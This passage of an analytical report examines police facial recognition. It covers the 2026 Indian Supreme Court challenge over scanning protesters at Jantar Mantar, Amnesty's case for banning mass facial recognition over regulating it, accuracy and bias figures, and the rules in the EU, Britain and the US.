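No court has decided whether the 2022 Act is constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to admit a challenge from the IFF and another group because a high court could hear it, according to Biometric Update's *Indian Supreme Court turns away challenges to prisoner biometrics, EC Aadhaar collection*. India has passed a data protection law since Masood filed his petition. BOOM's *Smile, You're At A Protest* explains that the law exempts state agencies from its rules on consent, notice and purpose when they process data for public order or crime prevention. Anushka Jain, a lawyer at the IFF, had predicted in early 2022 that the planned law would fail to give the protection needed.

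### Jantar Mantar in the Supreme Court

A dispute over scanning crowds in Delhi reached the Supreme Court. In July 2026 the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), a satirical political group, led student protests over a leaked medical entrance exam at Jantar Mantar, the capital's best-known protest site. Protesters and police clashed. Later that month police said facial recognition had identified 2,873 people with criminal records at the site.

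A.A. Rahim, a communist member of parliament's upper house from Kerala, petitioned the court on 28 July. He alleged that police had scanned thousands of protesters, journalists and bystanders using fixed cameras, drones and a vehicle with facial recognition. Rahim (2026) identified the vehicle as the "Ikshana", from the Indian camera company CP Plus, and made the company a respondent alongside the police, the home ministry and the National Crime Records Bureau. His lawyer, Menaka Guruswamy, told the judges that officers had also used camera glasses and that private companies were storing the data, according to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026).

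Rahim's legal argument resembles Masood's. He said that police acted in a "complete legal vacuum", that neither the 2022 Act nor Delhi's standing orders on protests authorise biometric surveillance of people at assemblies, and that the scanning failed all three parts of the Puttaswamy test. Police had admitted in reply to an information request that they had done no privacy impact assessment. He asked the court to stop such surveillance at peaceful assemblies until parliament passes a law that authorises and regulates it. This would be a moratorium, whereas Amnesty wants a permanent ban. He also asked for disclosure of the databases and contracts, and a way for people to see and delete their data.

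Delhi's police have written authorisation to use facial recognition, in an internal order of 9 June 2022. According to BOOM, the order allows its use for tracing missing children, identifying unclaimed bodies and investigating serious crime. According to The Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project*, the home ministry has described the order more loosely, as a basis for tracking "suspected individuals or known criminals". Screening a whole protest would be hard to justify under the first description but is arguably allowed under the second. Under either description, the police issued the order themselves, and the first part of the Puttaswamy test requires a law.

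The police answered Rahim in August with an affidavit denying indiscriminate surveillance. They wrote that the system "does not automatically capture, create, generate or maintain profiles of every individual present" and holds details only of people accused of serious offences. Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* reports that, by the police's count, 2,873 people were identified from 20 to 26 July, 92 of them linked to more than ten cases each. The police did not allege that all 2,873 had done anything wrong at the protest. Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch 'criminals'* reports that a special team would examine only those with records of serious offences such as murder and rape.

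### Two descriptions of one scan

According to LiveLaw (2026), Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, the government's lawyer, said at the hearing on 18 August that facial recognition "only captures hardened criminals", and Guruswamy replied that "they collect all pictures". The two lawyers were talking about different stages of one process.

Mehta was describing the last stage, when the system reports its matches and only people in the database should appear, while Guruswamy was describing the earlier filming and scanning of everybody in view.

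The police denial can be literally true if the computer discards the template of a student with no record, because police then do not "maintain" a profile of that student. But they have still processed the student's face and may still have the video, which they could search again later. Mehta's claim that the system captures only criminals is wrong if "captures" means filming or scanning, and could be right only if it means flagging.

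The legal dispute is over when an intrusion begins. If it begins only when police flag or store someone, the scan affected 2,873 people, whose photographs the police say they hold lawfully. If it begins when the software processes a face, the scan affected everyone whose face the cameras caught, and the state has to justify that under the Puttaswamy test. The second view seems better. An officer with an excellent memory could pick a wanted man out of a crowd without intruding on anyone else, but police use the software because it can check thousands of faces against a national database, which no officer can do.

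The software's accuracy in picking out criminals is also in doubt. Civilsdaily's *Police camera 'caught' murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest* describes the affidavit and a newspaper's check on it, but it is a second-hand summary for students preparing for civil service exams, so its details need some caution. It reports that 1,884 of the 2,873 people fell into a residual category outside the named serious offences, which is hard to reconcile with "hardened criminals". The affidavit also did not specify whether the people were convicts, accused, or merely named in a case.

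The newspaper compared 205 of the flagged people, nearly all accused of murder, attempted murder or rape, with police, jail and court records. At least 25 of them, or 12%, had been in Delhi prisons when the system placed them at the protest. The true number of errors is probably higher, because the check could expose a false match only if the person named was in prison. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the people in the database accused of such crimes were in prison that week, and that the software was equally likely to misidentify a protester as someone in prison or someone outside it. Then 25 errors involving prisoners would imply about 50 errors in all, a quarter of the sample.

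Delhi's police have said they treat a match as positive at 80%. That figure is probably a similarity score, in which case it doesn't mean that 80% of matches are correct. The police say they don't act on a match until officers have verified it in the field. A careful check should clear a man who was in jail at the time, but it may not clear somebody who was at home alone.

The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether the scanning was lawful. On 13 August 2026 Chief Justice Surya Kant and two other judges agreed to hear Rahim's petition together with earlier ones about the protest. Five days later the Chief Justice suggested that a committee could give an opinion before the court examined the issue. Civilsdaily describes an order, which it does not date, that quashed every police case arising from the student protests but let the government proceed against the 2,873 people the software had identified.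 If that summary is accurate, the court has allowed the government to act on the list before deciding whether the police could lawfully compile it. As of early December 2026, no later order on facial recognition appears to be public.

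## The argument for a ban instead of regulation

Rahim asked India's Supreme Court to stop the scanning of protests until parliament regulates it. Amnesty argues that no regulation could make such scanning acceptable. It adopted this position more than a year before its campaign reached Hyderabad.

### What Amnesty would ban

In June 2020 Amnesty International called for a ban on the use, development, production, sale and export of facial recognition for mass surveillance by police and other state agencies. In November 2021 it issued a demand with the Hyderabad findings that listed the same activities and added the private sector. Amnesty had already named private actors in April 2021, in its response to a draft European law. It described Ban the Scan in that response as opposing facial recognition "for identification", which is broader than mass surveillance because it includes a detective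 identifying one suspect from one photograph.

All of these demands would stop police scanning a crowd but still let people unlock phones with their faces. It is less clear whether they would stop the detective. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty UK addressed this question in evidence for the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). He said that mass facial recognition is "fundamentally incompatible" with human rights, and that one can then ask whether some uses are not mass surveillance. Amnesty asked the Scottish government to prohibit live use but only raised concerns about retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *Amnesty International urges Scotland to ban live facial recognition for law enforcement*.

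Amnesty also helped draft an open letter in June 2021, which more than 170 organisations signed. The version published by Amnesty International asks for a ban on recognition systems in publicly accessible spaces and places people can't avoid, whether a government or a company runs the system. The ban would cover recognition by gait and voice as well as by face. It would also cover "discriminatory targeted surveillance", so police could not avoid it by watching only one minority. Courts would have to exclude matches as evidence.

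The IFF helped draft that letter but has also asked for something closer to a moratorium. On the Hyderabad campaign site, Amnesty International reports that the IFF wants government use banned and also wants current projects halted until India passes a law with sufficient privacy safeguards. ARTICLE 19 (2024) cites an IFF request to the government for a three-year moratorium. A campaign can reasonably ask for both a ban and a pause, since a pause is easier to win. But a pause that ends once there are safeguards implies that safeguards could be enough, which the coalition rejects in its letter.

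### The argument in five steps

Put together, the June 2020 statement and the coalition letter make roughly this argument:

1. Indiscriminate mass surveillance is never a proportionate interference with privacy, free expression or peaceful assembly.
2. Better accuracy doesn't cure this, and it makes the surveillance more effective.
3. People are less likely to protest if they think the police can identify them.
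4. Whoever has the tools will always have an incentive to use them for more purposes.
5. No oversight could prevent abuse, so governments must ban the tools in public spaces.

The letter accepted that a moratorium could allow time for research and democratic debate, but rejected one on the grounds that it was "already clear" the research would show the technology to be incompatible with human rights. This reason is weak because it assumes the result of the research. A better reason is that moratoriums tend not to last. SHARE Foundation's *Beyond the Face* (2024) describes governments enacting moratoriums and then withdrawing them. Some large technology companies paused sales in 2020, and Human Rights Watch (2023) warned that at least one of them might be breaking its promise.

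### Can scanning a crowd be proportionate?

International human rights law, like the Puttaswamy test, allows proportionate intrusions on privacy, as INCLO's *Policing FRT* accepts. Amnesty therefore has to show why mass surveillance could never be proportionate.

Amnesty International sometimes treats mass surveillance as a privacy violation by definition. The glossary of its Hebron report defines mass surveillance as indiscriminate surveillance "in violation of the right to privacy", so people can then dispute only which systems count. The June 2020 statement's definition, bulk monitoring without individual suspicion, is more useful because somebody can check it against the facts of a case.

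In a May 2023 interview about Amnesty International's Hebron report, Mahmoudi distinguished phone owners, who agree to a scan, from people in a one-to-many system, which depends on a large database compiled without their knowledge or consent. He argued that such a system is mass surveillance "by design" because it can't work without that database. His argument fits Hebron well, where soldiers photographed Palestinians to fill the database, but it fits a database of people under arrest less well. Police also keep fingerprints without consent, and hardly anyone wants to abolish fingerprint records, so the lack of consent can't be the whole objection. Faces differ from fingerprints because a camera can collect them from a distance without people's knowledge.

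The hardest case for Amnesty is a 2020 British Court of Appeal judgment on a challenge by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man, to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The judges found the scanning unlawful, largely because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to send the cameras. But they also held that it was proportionate. They considered the effect on Bridges negligible, and said it did not carry more weight because many other people were affected in the same way.

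Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, gave the parliamentary committee an analogy that challenges this reasoning. In it, an officer at Westminster station takes everyone's fingerprints and promises to throw them away afterwards. Each passenger would lose only a few seconds, but the purpose is to check everybody, so it would be odd to judge the practice by its effect on one passenger. The judges probably gave too little weight to scale. Still, the analogy doesn't fully support Amnesty's "never", because many people would accept an hour of fingerprinting at one station to catch someone carrying a bomb.

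### What better accuracy would fix

In the earlier invented example, a live system scans 100,000 passers-by and wrongly matches about 100 of them, or 0.1%, to somebody on its watchlist. If ten people in the crowd really are on the list and the system finds nine of them, police get about 109 alerts, of which 8% are right. If the false-match rate were a hundred times lower, there would be about one false alert and 90% of the alerts would be right, but the system would still scan all 100,000 people.

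The example also explains why test scores and street results can differ so much. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* contrasts accuracy figures as high as 99.95% with London's early live trials, where a review could confirm only eight of 42 matches. Poor images explain part of such gaps, but even a system that is right about 99.9% of innocent passers-by will produce mostly false alerts if very few of the people walking past are wanted.

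Accuracy has improved greatly. The Federation of American Scientists puts errors in US government tests at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions, though accuracy is much lower on surveillance images. Carlo, a leading opponent of the technology, accepts that London's live system makes far fewer misidentifications than it used to. She also described a National Physical Laboratory study which reported that, above a certain threshold, the system's racial differences were not statistically significant. She objected that the trial was very small, and a small trial can easily miss a real difference.

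The same laboratory found very large racial differences in another system, which British police use to search custody photographs. Results published in December 2025 showed that a search at a low threshold returned a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people, with a rate of 9.9% for Black women. A higher threshold reduces these errors. The Federation of American Scientists expects that developers can reduce bias in the near term but not eliminate it.

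Better software would therefore address much of the complaint about wrongful arrests, but not all of it, because people decide what to do with the results. According to INCLO (2025), Detroit police arrested Robert Williams over a stolen watch after an analyst picked him from a list that ranked him as the ninth most likely match. A second algorithm returned 243 candidates, and Williams was not among them. A rule requiring independent evidence before an arrest might have protected him better than a new algorithm.

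Improving accuracy does not change whom the police look for. Inter Press Service points out that even a perfect algorithm would flag people of colour disproportionately if they were overrepresented on the watchlist. Police would also still scan passers-by whom they do not suspect of anything. The second result in the example above may be more worrying for Amnesty, because a police force can much more easily justify using a system every day if 90% of its alerts are correct.

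### Protest and function creep

Russia offers the clearest evidence that facial recognition can suppress protest. Loucaides reports in *The changing face of protest* that the rights group OVD-Info has documented 595 cases of its use against dissenters since 2021. In 141 of them, police detained activists on the Moscow metro as a precaution. One was Yulia Zhivtsova, an English teacher on her way to a shopping mall. Officers held her for several hours because there was an anti-war demonstration that day, though she had not planned to attend. Mass protests largely disappeared after spring 2022, but Russia had also introduced prison terms for criticising the army, so it's hard to say how much of the decline is due to facial recognition.

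Hungary is an apparent counterexample to the claim that facial recognition deters protest. In March 2025 its parliament restricted LGBTQ demonstrations and extended facial recognition to people who attend them. Budapest Pride then drew a record 200,000 to 300,000 people, according to ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*. The law may have prompted some people to attend and kept others at home, so the turnout doesn't disprove a deterrent effect. But it suggests that the effect depends on what people expect to happen after the police identify them, since people are more willing to risk a fine than prison.

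Mahmoudi told Loucaides that in Iran, where it was unclear how much facial recognition the state had, the system "doesn't necessarily need to be in place" to keep women from protesting, because the fear is the same. If he is right, a ban on use protects protesters only if they believe the police obey it. That is hard to believe when the cameras stay up and, as Mahmoudi said in the Hebron interview, most cities are "just one software upgrade away" from facial recognition everywhere. This may be the best reason for Amnesty to seek a ban on development and sales as well as use.

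Function creep has happened in many places. The US immigration agency ICE has used Mobile Fortify, a face-scanning app typically used at the border, in the country's interior, according to S.T.O.P. (2025). The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) reported that Hungary extended facial recognition to every petty offence. Delhi police scanned a student protest, although their written order covered missing children and serious crime. These cases show that creep is a serious risk, but not that it "always" happens. A parliament that can widen the permitted uses can also repeal a ban.

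### Whether any safeguard could be enough

The coalition's central claim is that no safeguards "could ever fully eliminate the threat". That is probably true, but a ban would not fully eliminate it either, since police can break a ban. It would be fairer to compare how much abuse would remain under regulation and under a ban.

There is some evidence that rules fail. Biometric Update's *Police surveillance, biometric data collection threatening right to protest* reports that police in South Florida ran protesters' pictures through a state database in 2020 without citing any crime, although the guidelines prohibited such searches. A ban is easier to enforce than a guideline of that kind, because an auditor only has to find a contract for the software, not examine the reason for each search. The coalition could have made this argument, but its letter mostly asserts that effective oversight is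 impossible.

Narrow watchlists, warrants and audits would also protect people better in some uses than in others. A warrant can limit whom the police are looking for, but it cannot limit whom a live camera scans. A retrospective search for one robbery suspect in a database of convicted people is hard to call indiscriminate if a judge approves it and an auditor can later check the record. False matches are still a real risk for the people in the database, as Williams's case shows. But the argument for a total ban is much weaker here than for live scanning, unless police search hours of street footage, which amounts to scanning the crowd later.

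The obvious objection to any ban is that facial recognition has benefits. The coalition wrote that these would "always be vastly outweighed", and SHARE's researchers reported that they had not found a single example of biometric mass surveillance keeping people safe. Those claims are hard to reconcile with British police figures. Carlo estimated that police scanned about 3 million faces in the first ten months of 2025 and that less than 0.1% of the scans led to an identification and an arrest. She concluded that AI had contributed to a massive expansion of mass surveillance. But her estimate also allows for up to 3,000 arrests, and some of those people may have been dangerous. To claim that the harm always outweighs the benefit, we would need to know how many of the arrests police would have made anyway. The same question applies to searches for missing children, where most people would accept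 a good deal of intrusion.

Lord Sewell, a member of the committee, asked Carlo and the other witnesses why accurate software wouldn't be better than officers who stop people on instinct. A witness quoted by openparliament.ca similarly told Canadian legislators that the alternative to facial recognition is the existing system, which also has errors and bias. This is a good objection to arguments based on error, but it is weaker against the argument that facial recognition scans everyone, because an officer acting on instinct can stop only a few people an hour.

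Others would ban particular uses rather than the technology itself. Daniel Therrien, then Canada's privacy commissioner, took this view in May 2019 because some police uses might serve the public good (openparliament.ca, 2019). Amnesty's demand is already limited to one use, mass surveillance, so the two positions are closer than they look, but they differ over whether to ban development and production. The same matching software can open an office door or search a crowd, and Amnesty has not explained how a regulator would tell which purpose a company was developing it for. A ban on selling the software to police for live use would be far easier to write.

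City A.M.'s *Moratoriums on facial recognition will do little to stem the tide* objected that bans treat a symptom and give people a false sense of safety. Mahmoudi claims less for a ban than that objection assumes. In February 2022, in a remark quoted by Governing, he called a ban "a much-needed first step towards dismantling racist policing".

### Rules in the European Union and Britain

The European Union came close to adopting the ban Amnesty wanted. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to prohibit several kinds of biometric mass surveillance, but negotiations with the member states weakened the text, according to ARTICLE 19. Since February 2025 the resulting AI Act has barred police from most live identification in public places. They may still use it to search for specific missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, respond to an imminent threat to life or a terrorist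 threat, and look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, and the country must have passed a law allowing it.

Retrospective searches face looser conditions, much as Amnesty had warned in 2021. Those conditions were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. In *EU*, Amnesty International adviser Mher Hakobyan called the failure to agree a full ban "a hugely missed opportunity".

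Hungary's plan to use facial recognition at marches is an early test of the Act. A petty offence falls far short of the Act's threshold for live use, but the strictest limits may not apply if police film a march and match the faces afterwards. The Commission was examining whether the plan was legal, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. The case supports Amnesty's complaint about loopholes, but it is weaker evidence against regulation in general, because a law that treated live and later matching alike would close this loophole.

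Britain has let police expand their use of facial recognition without a dedicated law. London's first permanent facial recognition cameras went live in Croydon in October 2025, and police watchlists have included children as young as 12, according to INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*. The Home Office opened a consultation on a legal framework in December 2025, more than five years after the Bridges judgment. Nottinghamshire's police were preparing their own rollout in August 2026 and called the technology "just another tool to fight crime", according to Collings (2026) in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*. Police have gone ahead while ministers think about the rules, which is a strong argument for at least a moratorium. It isn't evidence that strict rules fail, because Britain hasn't tried them.

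In its work on principles for police use, INCLO takes a position between Amnesty's and Britain's. It doesn't treat the rights at stake as absolute, but wants governments to examine a system's full life cycle before allowing it, including the databases it searches, how police store and destroy templates, and who independently oversees the police. It also warns that perfect accuracy would multiply the risks. No police force discussed here has met conditions that strict, so the claim that such conditions would fail is untested.

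### What became of the American bans

In an Amnesty International UK release for the New York launch, Mahmoudi pointed out that other major American cities had already banned facial recognition and said New York must do the same. More than 20 US jurisdictions have now banned their local police from using it, according to the ACLU.

Many of the bans are weaker than they sound. ARTICLE 19 found exemptions for criminal investigations and missing people, which are the uses police most want, and noted that some cities had reversed their bans. After New Orleans did so in 2022, its police used the technology on Black people more than 90% of the time, according to a report cited in Biometric Update's *Those wronged by facial recognition join rights groups*. So bans can be weakened just as Amnesty expects regulation to be, although the surviving ones show that this isn't inevitable.

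City bans also don't bind federal officers. ICE agents using Mobile Fortify can scan anyone, regardless of citizenship, without giving them a chance to refuse, and they keep the photographs for 15 years even when they match nobody, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. A bill introduced in Congress and endorsed by EPIC (2026) would prohibit immigration officers from acquiring or using the technology.
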